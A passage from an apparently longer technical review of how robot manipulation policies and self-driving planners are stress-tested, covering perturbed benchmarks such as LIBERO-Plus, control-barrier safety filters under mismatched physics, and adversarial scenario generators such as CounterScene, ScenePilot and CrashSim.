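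The direction of the changes is more informative. If a changed condition had no systematic effect, episodes should switch from success to failure about as often as from failure to success. A split at least as uneven as the 21 to 6 for the medium camera change would then occur only about 0.6% of the time, so that loss is almost certainly real. For the mildest shift in starting position, the split was 14 to 8, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time. The severe camera turn produced four more successes than the medium one, which is also too few to suggest that a bigger turn helps.

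The clean score of 59 may be slightly too high. The four tasks also scored 59 out of 80 in the screening that selected them, and if those are the same runs, some tasks may have qualified partly by luck. That would exaggerate every loss measured against the clean score. The effect is probably small, because the three dimmed conditions also average almost exactly 59.

Wang and colleagues also recorded how far each run got. For the lettuce task, the milestones are turning on the tap, getting the lettuce under the water, and washing it for long enough. The medium camera change and the mildest blur each led to 15 fewer successes in 80 runs, lowering the success rate by 0.188. Among the episodes that newly failed, 4 of 21 (19.0%) failed before the first milestone with the turned cameras and 8 of 22 (36.4%) with the blur, a difference that chance could easily produce. The result is clearer for the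 strongest blur, where all 59 newly failed episodes ended before the first milestone.

Two changes in conditions can lower a robot's success rate equally but differ in safety because they make it fail at different stages of the task. For example, a robot that fails after turning on a tap leaves the water running, which is less safe than never reaching the tap.

### Training on altered scenes

Pairs can also help to decide which changes a robot should practise. *It's Not Just More Demos* (D'urso, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts with two simulated tasks, passing a cube from one arm to another and stacking one cube on another. Policies trained to copy demonstrations succeeded in 96% and 90% of clean runs. The researchers then tested them in 22 conditions that changed the colours, moved the shadows, added irrelevant objects or put a cloth under the cubes. Average success fell to 30% and 32%,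 although none of these changes affects what the arm should do.

To find the most troublesome changes without running the robot, D'urso and colleagues show the policy two images of the same moment, one clean and one altered, and measure how much its chosen action moves:

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert N(a_t^{\text{altered}}) - N(a_t^{\text{clean}}) \right\rVert$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at moment $t$, $T$ is the number of moments compared, and $N$ rescales the parts of the action so that none dominates. The robot generally failed more often in conditions with larger drift $d$ (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.95).

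They then chose 20 or 30 short stretches of altered video that provoked large and varied errors, paired them with the original demonstrated actions, and trained the policies further. They also tested the policies on colours, shadow angles and distracting objects that had played no part in the repair:

| Task and training | Changes used for repair | New changes, average | New changes, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
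| Passing, before repair | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| Passing, 20 chosen examples | 96% | 57% | 43% |
| Passing, 500 random examples | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Stacking, before repair | 32% | 4% | 2% |
| Stacking, 30 chosen examples | 76% | 48% | 2% |
| Stacking, 500 random examples | 89% | 57% | 28% |

The repaired policies learned something that carried over to other colours and shadows. The repaired policy fell from 96% on the familiar changes to 57% on the new ones, but the new conditions were also harder, since even the unrepaired policy fell from 30% to 2%. The repair added 66 percentage points on the familiar changes and 55 on the new ones. For stacking, it added 44 points on both.

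For a safety case, though, how well the policy performs matters more than how much it improved. Someone who had seen only the 96% figure would have badly overestimated how the robot copes with a new tablecloth. In stacking, the repaired policy still failed 98% of the time in the worst new condition, the same as before the repair, even though the robot had practised other examples of the same kinds of change. D'urso and colleagues also found that practising only one kind of change left at least one condition with no successes, so good performance with odd colours and shadows gives little reason to expect good performance when, say, the camera has slipped.

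The researchers trained each repaired policy only three times and do not claim statistical significance. They also say that drift measures sensitivity and does not guarantee safety. A policy may respond to an altered image with a different but equally good movement, or with a small error that grows later in the run.

### Altered versions of a standard benchmark

Most developers of vision-language-action policies report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which good policies now succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for shifts in object positions too small for people to notice. A policy can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

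When the researchers moved the target object further, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time beyond 0.2 of the simulator's units, and the stronger π0.5 failed every time beyond about 0.4. The arm went to where the object had been during training. When the researchers swapped a bottle of salad dressing for a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on empty space.

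*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven conditions separately and tested ten policies. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 97.1% of the original tasks. Its success rate fell to 92.4% with a new background, 59.7% with the camera in another place, and 37.2% with the arm starting in another pose. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera changed and to 6.6% when the starting pose changed. Some of these changes are large. In *LIBERO-Plus*, the camera may move to twice its original distance or swing far around the scene, whereas Wang and colleagues turned theirs by at most 10°.

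A second camera on the robot's wrist helps a lot when the external camera moves. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored only 16.8% in that condition. A policy that seems to understand the scene better than another may therefore owe its result to better placed cameras.

Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs. Suppose a robot succeeds in 96% of clean runs and in 72% with either of two changes. Each change preserves three quarters of the successes, so if the two acted independently, both together should preserve $0.75 \times 0.75$ of them, which gives 54%. In general, the independent prediction for changes $A$ and $B$ is

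$$s_{AB} = \frac{s_A \, s_B}{s_0},$$

where $s_0$ is the clean success rate. Using 2,000 trials per condition, Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than independence predicts. Testing one condition at a time is the best way to find out which condition causes trouble, but multiplying the results gives too rosy a picture of a kitchen that is dim and also has a badly placed camera. Finding the most dangerous combination takes a search.

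Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. Fei and colleagues trained one policy on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, which raised its overall success rate from 67.9% to 79.5%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, with 98.2% on the original tasks and 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose. Moved cameras and heavily rearranged objects remain difficult.

Pairing is also useful when the scenario stays the same and the policy changes. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies on the same 1,506 altered LIBERO tasks. In one comparison using moved cameras, the new policy solved 31 tasks that the old one failed, and the old one solved 28 that the new one failed. Their success rates were nearly equal even though they failed on different tasks. With one run per task, some of those differences will be luck.

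The number of episodes also limits what a score can show. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the official LIBERO-PRO test uses 200 episodes for each combination of task suite and change. With that many episodes, a measured success rate of 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. The test can therefore show that a policy's success rate has collapsed, but it has far too few episodes to measure a failure that occurs once in ten thousand.

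### New instructions in the same scene

In tests by Fei and colleagues, rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 15.6 points, much less than moving the camera did. The drop may have been small because the policy makes little use of the instruction. When they deleted the instruction, the policy did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it usually reached for the original object. Zhou and colleagues saw the same behavior when they replaced the instruction with "xxx" and the arm still performed the task it had learned.

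The policy passed the rewording test largely because its actions depended little on the words. For each input, testers therefore need to pair every change the robot should ignore with one it should act on.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such changes. Each of its 50 tasks keeps the layout of a LIBERO scene but asks for something else that the robot could do there. The table gives success rates. The last two columns show how often the robot did the new task and how often it did the old one instead.

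| Policy | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: new task | New instruction: old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Even if the new tasks are harder, that can't explain why the robots kept completing the old ones. Fang and colleagues also removed the old target from some of the scenes without changing the new instruction. Average success at the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%, which shows that the old target had been drawing the arm away.

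The problem also appeared on a real arm. The researchers trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. It then touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right one. These figures are rough because each instruction had only ten trials. The researchers made the training data lopsided on purpose, but real training data is often lopsided too, since people usually record the same few tasks in each room.

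Their remedy uses a paired comparison while the robot is working. At each step, the system computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}), \qquad \omega > 1.$$

This raised π0.5's success rate on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered the rate at which it did the old task instead from 60.9% to 36.2%, though it still did the old task more often than the new one.

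### Task success and harm

Nearly all of these studies count completed tasks, which doesn't show whether the robot acted safely. A robot that stacks the bowls but hits somebody's elbow on the way counts as a success, while one that stops halfway because it can't make out the cabinet counts as a failure, though stopping may be the safest thing to do. The 59 failures caused by heavy blur could all have been harmless, and any of the 59 successes without blur could have included an uncounted collision.

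A safety test can use the same pairs but score them with a hazard function of the kind Dorofeev and colleagues define, which flags dangerous states such as contact with a person or a knife pointing at one. The tester then counts how often a change turns a run without dangerous states into a run with one. RoboCasa-Shift leaves out tasks that the robot does badly, which makes sense when measuring lost success. A safety test would have to include them, because a robot that does a task badly can still hurt people.

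The existing results suggest which hazards to test first. An arm that reaches for where an object used to be may also reach there when a hand is in the way. A robot that continues its usual task after a new instruction may also ignore "leave that alone". Both possibilities are reasons to run tests with a hand in the scene, and the existing success rates can't replace those tests.

### Safety filters when the physics changes

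Studies of safety filters usually do count collisions. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, a number $b$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. The filter lets the robot do what it wants as long as

$$\dot b \ge -\gamma b,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest action that satisfies the condition.

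Suppose $b$ is the distance to a wall and $\gamma$ is 2 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 1 m from the wall, but only 0.2 m/s at 10 cm, so it slows down smoothly and never reaches the wall. Following that limit from 2 m/s requires a deceleration of $\gamma \times 2 = 4$ m/s². On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the wheels can deliver up to 6.9 m/s². At 0.35 they can deliver only 3.4 m/s², so the robot exceeds the speed limit even though the filter's calculation is correct, because the guarantee covers only the physics in the designer's model.

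*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best controlled experiments of this kind. It simulates a small model racing car on a cluttered track 50 m long and 4 m wide. The car's tyres lose grip and its motors respond with a delay. The safety filter learns the car's dynamics from data and also learns which states are safe. A state counts as safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated for 1.5 seconds, avoids the obstacle. At 5 m/s, this rule forbids about 1.5 m more space in front of an obstacle than a rule that only requires the car not to touch it.

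The researchers froze all settings, generated 200 new layouts, and ran the car's planner on each with and without the filter. A run was unsafe if the car hit something or left the track.

| 4.0 m/s, 200 layouts | Reached the goal | Unsafe | Stalled or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 |
| Planner with learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 |
| Planner with filter for a simpler car | 55 | 70 | 75 |

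On 12 layouts only the unfiltered car was unsafe, and on no layout was only the filtered car unsafe. If the filter made no difference, a split that extreme would have a probability of $2 \times 0.5^{12} \approx 0.0005$. Even so, the filtered car's record of no unsafe runs in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The filter reduced unsafe runs by 12 but increased stalls by 11. A stalled car endangers nobody else on an empty race track, but it would be a hazard on a motorway.

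In the last row, adding a safety filter made the car much more dangerous because the filter relied on the wrong physics. Its equations assume that the tyres never slip. The car was unsafe on 35% of layouts with the filter, compared with 6% with the planner alone. At 3.5 m/s, the figures were 29% and 0.5%.

Vamsi and colleagues also varied the friction and report that the learned filter keeps its advantage even when the true friction differs greatly from the value its models were trained on. The filter may still fail on a very slippery track, because it limits sideways acceleration to 80% of what the tyres can provide at a friction coefficient of 1.0. If the true coefficient drops below 0.8, the limit allows turns that the tyres cannot make.

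Other tests show filters working against the disturbances their designers planned for. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) simulates a walking humanoid whose dynamics differ from its controller's model. The feet pass more than 3 cm into each other without the filter but stay apart with it. In *Robust Safety-Critical Control of Integrator Chains with Mismatched Perturbations* (2025), a simulated vehicle under disturbances hits an obstacle when it uses an ordinary barrier filter but avoids the collision when it uses a filter designed for disturbances. These are single demonstrations, and neither shows how large a disturbance would make the successful filter fail.

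In simulations from *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), increasing the number of obstacles was enough to make collisions more frequent. With 20 obstacles, the robot collided in 19.4% of runs without a filter and in 10.8% with one. Avoiding one obstacle can mean steering towards another, and with limited motor power there may be no action that satisfies every constraint. The filter's guarantee also assumes continuous control, but the filter acts only at intervals.

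Filters that work from camera images can also fail because they rely on a world model to predict what an action will lead to, and the prediction can be wrong. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car drives towards a danger zone that is missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe spot on the other side. A filter that relies on this prediction lets the car continue.

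Seo and colleagues therefore train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a danger in itself. They tested this on a simulated arm that must pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. The arm caused a failure in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with an ordinary image-based filter and 20% with theirs. Timeouts rose from 1% to 8% of runs.

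Seo and colleagues set the threshold for "strong disagreement" using only familiar data. The resulting statistical guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't ensure that the filter will notice unfamiliar ones. They also assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur while the robot is working. Dimmed lights, turned cameras and stray objects on the table would violate that assumption, so the 20% figure doesn't show how the filter would perform in the altered kitchens of RoboCasa-Shift.

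## Simulator experiments that search for dangerous changes

In RoboCasa-Shift, Wang and colleagues decided in advance how far to dim the lights and turn the cameras. This makes the comparison fair but gives only twelve altered versions of each starting state. These would miss a failure that occurs only when the lamp is slightly dim, the camera slightly turned and the bowl slightly misplaced. A search uses the result of each run to choose the next change, so the runs gradually concentrate on changes that are likely to make the robot fail.

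### The search problem

Let $s$ be the original scenario, $\pi$ the safety policy and $\Delta$ the set of changes that the tester permits. Let $F(\pi, s, \delta)$ be 1 if the robot fails after the change $\delta$, and 0 otherwise. A tester who wants the smallest dangerous change solves

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\pi, s, \delta) = 1,$$

and one who wants the likeliest dangerous change solves

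$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \log p(\delta \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\pi, s, \delta) = 1.$$

The two problems have the same answer if the conditions vary independently, each follows a bell curve centered on its original value, and the tester measures each change in standard deviations. In the earlier stopping example, a small loss of friction combined with a slightly slower reaction was a smaller change than the loss of friction that caused a crash by itself, and was about 1.2 times as likely.

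Nearly all the early runs in a search are passes, so pass or fail results alone give little guidance on what to try next. Most searches therefore also use how close each run came to failure. If the car stops 20 cm short of the pedestrian in one run and 1.7 m short in another, the first is the better one to vary further.

Adaptive stress testing works this way. Researchers developed it in the mid-2010s for ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A learning program chose the random events in a simulated encounter, such as how the pilots flew, and tried to bring about a near collision. In simplified form, it maximised

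$$R = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) - c\,d,$$

where $x_t$ is the event chosen at time $t$, $s_t$ the situation at that moment, $d$ the distance by which the aircraft missed each other (zero if they came dangerously close), and $c$ a positive weight. Improbable events lower the score, so the program looks for an ordinary way to cause a near collision. According to Nishiyama and colleagues, Koren and colleagues later applied the method to cars by searching over the movements of pedestrians at a crossing. Corso and colleagues then added a check for whether the car was at fault and a reward for crashes unlike those already found.

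The set $\Delta$ largely determines what a search finds. If other drivers may do anything, crashes are easy to produce but mostly unrealistic, and if they may only repeat what they did in the recording, there are no crashes to find. Because a search is designed to find failures, the share of its runs that fail is not the robot's failure rate in use.

### Removing the behaviour that kept a scene safe

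*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded traffic in which nothing went wrong. It looks for the one road user whose behaviour kept the scene safe, such as a driver who waited at a side road, and generates a version in which that driver doesn't wait.

To choose the road user, they compare the recorded path of the car under test with everyone else's. For each pair they find the point where the paths come closest, even if the two vehicles were there at different times. If the vehicles travel in roughly the same direction, they count as following each other, and otherwise as crossing. The danger score is

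$$\text{crossing: } \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{\Delta t + 0.5}, \qquad \text{following: } \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{d_{\min} + 1},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is their relative speed in m/s, $\Delta t$ the time between their arrivals in seconds, and $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance between their paths in metres.

Suppose the car under test drives through a junction at 10 m/s. A van on the side road waits, then crosses the same spot 2 s after the car at 5 m/s. The paths meet at a right angle, so the relative speed is $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2} \approx 11.2$ m/s and the van's score is $11.2 / 2.5 \approx 4.5$. A cyclist who crosses at the van's speed but 4 s after the car scores $11.2/4.5 \approx 2.5$. A third vehicle approaches from behind in the same lane, 5 m/s faster than the car. Its path overlaps the car's, so $d_{\min}$ is about 0 and its score is 5.

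The program picks the van because a crossing vehicle that arrives within 5 s of the car and scores at least 0.05 takes priority over any following vehicle, whatever the following vehicle's score. The formula also has a weakness. The third vehicle would score 5 whether it was 5 m or 50 m behind the car, because $d_{\min}$ compares paths, not positions at the same moment.

The score is a rule of thumb based on speed and timing, though Jing and colleagues describe it as how much risk a road user's behaviour is holding back. A van that waited for the car and a van that happened to arrive 2 s later get the same score, although only the first driver acted to prevent a crash.

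The next step takes away the safety margin. The world model in CounterScene is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise in place of everyone's future paths and removes the noise in 100 small steps until plausible paths remain. It has learned from ordinary traffic. During this process, the program repeatedly adjusts the van's path in two ways:

- In space, it pulls the van towards the conflict point, where the paths meet.
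- In time, it shrinks the target gap between the arrivals to $\Delta t' = \Delta t\,(1 - p)$ once the progress $p$ passes one half. The van's 2 s gap becomes 1 s at $p = 0.5$, 0.5 s at $p = 0.75$ and zero at the end.

The adjustments start weakly and become 15 times as strong by the end, so the early steps can settle on a normal-looking path. Further terms penalise jerky movement and driving off the road. (The main description of the method treats $p$ as progress in removing the noise, but the detailed formula calculates it from the time elapsed in the simulated drive.)

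The program adjusts only the van. The other vehicles follow the world model, which updates its predictions for everyone every half second from the new positions, so a car behind the van can brake when the van pulls out. But the world model sees only the first 3 s of the recording, so the other drivers do what typical drivers might do next, not what the recorded drivers did. Jing and colleagues use the whole recording to decide which vehicle to change, but they don't infer the episode's hidden facts from it, as the first of Pearl's three steps requires.

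For each of 100 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, CounterScene and five other methods each generated 16 versions and kept the most dangerous. The table shows results for four of the methods, averaged over drives of 8, 9 and 10 s. CTG steers traffic with written rules, CCDiff picks the vehicle with the shortest time to collision, and STRIVE adjusts paths to cause a crash while staying close to learned traffic patterns.

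| Method | Scenes with a collision | Average distance from recorded positions |
|---|---|---|
| CTG | 2.0% | 2.48 m |
| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 m |
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 m |
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 m |

Jing and colleagues report a collision rate of 22.7% for CounterScene against 12.3% for CCDiff, which they call the strongest baseline, and a trajectory error of 1.88 against 2.09. CCDiff stayed closer to the recordings than the other baselines, but STRIVE caused more collisions. With 100 scenes, CounterScene's lead in collision rate is about two standard errors over CCDiff and only slightly more than one over STRIVE. The detailed results are also noisy, with CCDiff causing collisions in 18% of scenes in 7 s drives but 9% in 8 s drives, even though a longer drive leaves more time to crash. On a second dataset, nuPlan, CounterScene and CCDiff both reached 40.2% after 7 s, though CounterScene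 again stayed closer to the recordings.

Another comparison used the same steering method throughout and varied only how it chose which vehicle to steer. Choosing by danger score produced collisions in 11.0% of scenes, compared with 10.0% when choosing at random. The average distance from the recorded positions was 0.72 m with the danger score and 1.02 m with the random choice. Picking a suitable vehicle therefore does little to make a crash more likely, but it lets the program cause one with less change to the recorded traffic.

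The distance from the recordings is an imperfect measure of realism because it is averaged over all the vehicles in the scene. If one car out of 20 ends up an average of 20 m from where it really drove, that adds only 1 m to the scene's average. More importantly, Jing and colleagues name no driving software under test, so the 22.7% measures how good the method is at producing collisions, not how safe any particular car is.

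### How much misbehaviour a car can tolerate

A search can also give each scenario a number that allows comparison between cars. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness*, replay an uneventful drive and make the other road users behave a little worse each time. The counterfactual safety margin is the smallest amount of misbehaviour that makes a collision reasonably likely:

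$$\lambda^* = \min \{\lambda : P(\text{collision} \mid \lambda) > \varepsilon\}.$$

$\lambda$ is the intensity of the misbehaviour, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that prevents a single unusual run from determining the result. Suppose a car brakes while the driver behind looks away, and $\lambda$ is how long that driver looks away. If 100 reruns at each duration produce no collisions at 0.4 s, 3 at 0.6 s and 30 at 0.8 s, then with $\varepsilon = 5\%$ the margin lies between 0.6 and 0.8 s.

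Zanardi and colleagues define five kinds of misbehaviour by other drivers: becoming more aggressive, looking away for a while, ignoring stop signs and red lights, reacting late, and failing to see the car until it is very close. Three of these only change what the simulated driver sees or when, so they would work even with driver models whose inner workings are unknown.

An insurer or regulator often has a company's driving logs but not its software. For such cases, Zanardi and colleagues calculate lower and upper bounds on the margin. For the lower bound, the car repeats its recorded path whatever the others do. For the upper bound, it makes the best possible manoeuvre. If the replayed car crashes once the driver behind looks away for 0.5 s, and the ideal car crashes only once the driver looks away for 1.5 s, the true margin should be between these values. The lower bound assumes that the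 car's reaction would do more good than harm, but a car that swerved into the next lane could do worse than one that carried on.

They tested the idea on simulated drives in sets of 100. Collisions became more frequent on average as the misbehaviour got worse, as the definition requires, though in some individual drives a very large disturbance avoided the collision. They then handicapped a simulated driver by adding a 0.2 s delay or hiding everything more than 10 m away, and both handicaps reduced the safety margin. Margins showed no marked trend between slow and fast traffic, but the injuries predicted at the margin were worse in fast traffic. The margin therefore has to be paired with an estimate of harm, since equal margins at 30 and 80 km/h don't mean equal danger.

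Margins for different kinds of misbehaviour are also hard to combine. Judging whether 0.7 s of inattention is worse than going unseen until 10 m away requires knowing how often each happens. Zanardi and colleagues suggest estimating these frequencies from insurance claims and from the misbehaviour that self-driving cars record around them.

### Unavoidable crashes and unnatural behaviour

The main objection to these searches is that they produce unavoidable crashes or unrealistic behaviour. Either fault can occur without the other. A child running out 2 m in front of a moving car is realistic, but the car can't stop in time. A car that detects the danger promptly can easily avoid a driver who spends ten seconds slowly steering into oncoming traffic, but people don't drive that way. Testers have tried three remedies, none of which fixes both faults completely.

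The first is to rerun the last moments before a crash with a different planner. Nishiyama and colleagues did this for a simple planner that drove straight through a junction. In one scene an oncoming car turned across its path, and in the other a car came from a side road. The other cars used 50 learned driving styles, which were either similar or varied. The researchers rewound each crash by 2 s and tried up to 100 other settings before turning to a separate collision-avoiding agent. Each row of the table covers 15,000 runs.

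| Scene and other drivers | Crashes | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by the other agent | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning car, similar styles | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Turning car, varied styles | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Side road, similar styles | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Side road, varied styles | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

When the other cars drove in varied styles, 293 of the 388 crashes were avoidable. In some of the others, another car left its course and drove straight at the car under test. The varied drivers had learned only to reach their own destinations in different ways, not to cause crashes, which probably helps explain why so many were avoidable.

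The count depends on how far back the rerun starts. The car in this simulator drove at up to 2 m/s and braked at up to 1 m/s², so 2 s gave it just enough time to stop. At motorway speeds, 2 s would not be enough, and many crashes that began with a mistake 5 s earlier would count as unavoidable.

The second remedy builds the physical limits into the search. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, look for scenarios that are physically solvable but still defeat the car. They train a program to control the other vehicles with the objective

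$$\max J_\phi \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_\sigma \ge \varepsilon.$$

$J_\phi$ adds up the predicted risk of a collision over the run, and $J_\sigma$ adds up a feasibility score $\sigma$, with later moments counting less in both. The feasibility score starts from the distance that two vehicles need if both brake as hard as they can without any delay. When they meet head-on, this is

$$d = \frac{v_1^2}{2a_1} + \frac{v_2^2}{2a_2}.$$

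Ruan and colleagues assume that the car under test can brake at 3 m/s² and the other vehicle at 4 m/s². If each drives at 10 m/s, they need a combined $16.7 + 12.5 = 29.2$ m to stop. The score $\sigma$ also counts sideways movement in the time left, and it drops below zero when neither braking nor steering could prevent the crash. Whenever $\sigma$ falls below the current threshold, or is about to, the program stops learning to be more dangerous and learns to restore feasibility.

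Varying the threshold during training showed how danger trades off against feasibility. Collisions occurred in 37.6% of runs with thresholds between 0 and 0.1, in 10.7% of those between 0.2 and 0.3, and in none at 0.35. Nearly all the crashes therefore came from scenarios close to the physical limit.

The head-on calculation assumes that the attacking vehicle brakes too. If that vehicle keeps coming, the car under test can't prevent the crash by braking, however large the gap. Some scenarios may therefore count as solvable even though the car could not have avoided the crash on its own.

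Ruan and colleagues kept the ten most dangerous runs that ScenePilot generated on each of 80 routes and replayed them with three learned driving policies. The policies crashed in 89.3% of these scenarios, compared with 83.1% of those from ChatScene, the best earlier method. ScenePilot also produced fewer physically impossible moments before the crash than ChatScene did.

The high crash rates are due in large part to the weakness of the policies, which can make a search look very powerful. Each policy receives only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its turning rate, and whether there is a vehicle in front. It cannot tell how fast another car is approaching from the side, so it may be unable to avoid a crash that the vehicle could physically avoid. In a separate test on left turns, Ruan and colleagues searched for failures of the CARLA simulator's own autopilot.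 The autopilot crashed in 11 of the 100 resulting scenarios. TransFuser, a learned driver that uses cameras and other sensors, crashed in 16, while the three simple policies crashed in 57, 79 and 88.

Comparing generated scenarios with real crashes addresses the other fault, unnatural behaviour. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* that people in real crashes usually notice the danger and brake, though too late. In scenarios from STRIVE and another generator, the attacking car mostly accelerates into the collision.

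CrashSim starts from a recorded safe scene. A vision-language model is given a bird's-eye picture of the traffic and picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash. The system then finds a similar crash in a small library of real ones and transfers its motion to the chosen vehicle, including the moments when the driver noticed the danger and reacted. A diffusion model fills in the rest of the traffic. If the library has no close enough match, CrashSim generates the scenario without a real crash to guide it.

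Emergency reactions made up 32% of the lead-up and collision in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% when the researchers removed the crash library, so the library closes about half of the gap. The researchers also compared how often each of five broad types of crash occurred, such as rear-end conflicts and conflicts at junctions. About 9% of CrashSim's crashes would have to change type to match the real distribution (a distance of 0.093), compared with 28% without the vision-language model.

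Some of the resemblance is by design, because Peng and colleagues steer CrashSim towards the timings and types of real crashes and then measure how well it matches them. The real crashes also involved human drivers. A driverless car that brakes abruptly for a plastic bag may provoke crashes that are rare in those records, and a test that copies the records would contain too few of them.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios and tested five planners on them. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst planners was 0.58, compared with 0.08 in ordinary driving. The scenarios are useful for telling planners apart, although almost any harder scenarios might do the same. However, Peng and colleagues generated the other cars' movements around the recorded drive before putting each planner in control. A planner that drives more slowly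 than the original driver may therefore avoid a crash because it arrives late, whether or not it noticed any danger. They name more reactive traffic as future work.

### A red team and a blue team for household robots

These searches all concern traffic, where the dangerous changes are mostly movements of other vehicles. Homes vary in more ways. Dorofeev and colleagues point out that a rule such as "handle fragile objects carefully" means something different for an everyday cup than for an antique vase, and that a safe distance from the table edge depends on how slippery the table is and whether children or pets live there.

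Their proposed game would deal with this by having two programs take turns. The red team constructs hazardous situations that the current safety policy doesn't prevent, and the blue team changes the policy to prevent them. In the kindergarten example, the red team might find that a child's bump knocks off a can placed 12 cm from the table's edge. The blue team could then raise the required margin from 10 to 15 cm. Next, the red team might construct a scene with a table 25 cm wide, where no spot satisfies the new rule and the robot keeps holding the can. The blue team would then have to add a rule about where else to put it.

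Dorofeev and colleagues have not tested this game. They describe the work as a problem formulation and a proposed design. Their pilot, the earlier experiment with a can near a table edge, had no red team or repeated rounds. The model's warnings were nearly always correct (precision 0.99), but it missed 31% of the unsafe frames (recall 0.69).

They consider the high precision desirable because false alarms undermine trust in the robot. But misses are the more serious problem for a safety filter, and the 31% miss rate may understate it. Neighbouring video frames look much alike, so the model probably misses certain placements altogether rather than a random third of the frames, in which case watching for longer wouldn't help.

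Dorofeev and colleagues think that the hardest cases are cans close to the permitted limit, which were rare in the training data, and that a red team would supply more of them. This is plausible, and would be easy to test by comparing a model trained on placements that a red team chose with one trained on the same number of random placements. The game would still need sensible restrictions on what the red team may do, because otherwise it could always win by having somebody tip the table over.

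### Why a repaired policy can fail a new search

The natural response to finding a failure is to repair the policy, and the repaired policy will usually pass the scenarios that exposed the old one. But the search chose those scenarios because they were dangerous for the old policy. If $\delta^*$ is the smallest change that made the old policy fail, passing at $\delta^*$ shows only that the new policy handles that one change. The smallest change that makes the new policy fail may be a different one, and may even be smaller than $\delta^*$.

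A search finds only some of a policy's failures. Suppose a policy has 50 separate weak spots, and a search finds 10 before the tester runs out of time. If the engineers repair all 10, the policy passes every old test but still has 40 weak spots. A search that starts from other scenarios, or allows other changes, may find one of them quickly.

A repair can also create new failures. In one crash that Nishiyama and colleagues examined, the car in front stopped at a corner. The car under test braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because the planner checked only for vehicles within a limited angle ahead. A wider angle would have prevented this crash, but they warn that it could also change how the car drives elsewhere. For instance, the car might brake for vehicles that are only passing by and get hit from behind.

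Ruan and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the search matters. They retrained a driving policy on dangerous scenarios from either ScenePilot or ChatScene, separately for each of eight traffic situations. They then tested the retrained policies on routes held out of training, using about 40 scenarios per situation pooled from different generators. The table gives the collision rates for four of the situations and the average over all eight.

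| Situation | Before retraining | Retrained on ChatScene | Retrained on ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on a straight road | 95% | 5% | 20% |
| Obstacle after a turn | 85% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Lane change | 77.5% | 55% | 12.5% |
| Left turn across traffic | 85% | 40% | 7.5% |
| Average of all eight | 85.4% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Both kinds of retraining helped a great deal, including on new routes, but the remaining weaknesses differed. After retraining on ChatScene's scenarios, the problem would have looked nearly solved in tests of only the first two situations, but the policy for lane changes still crashed more than half the time.

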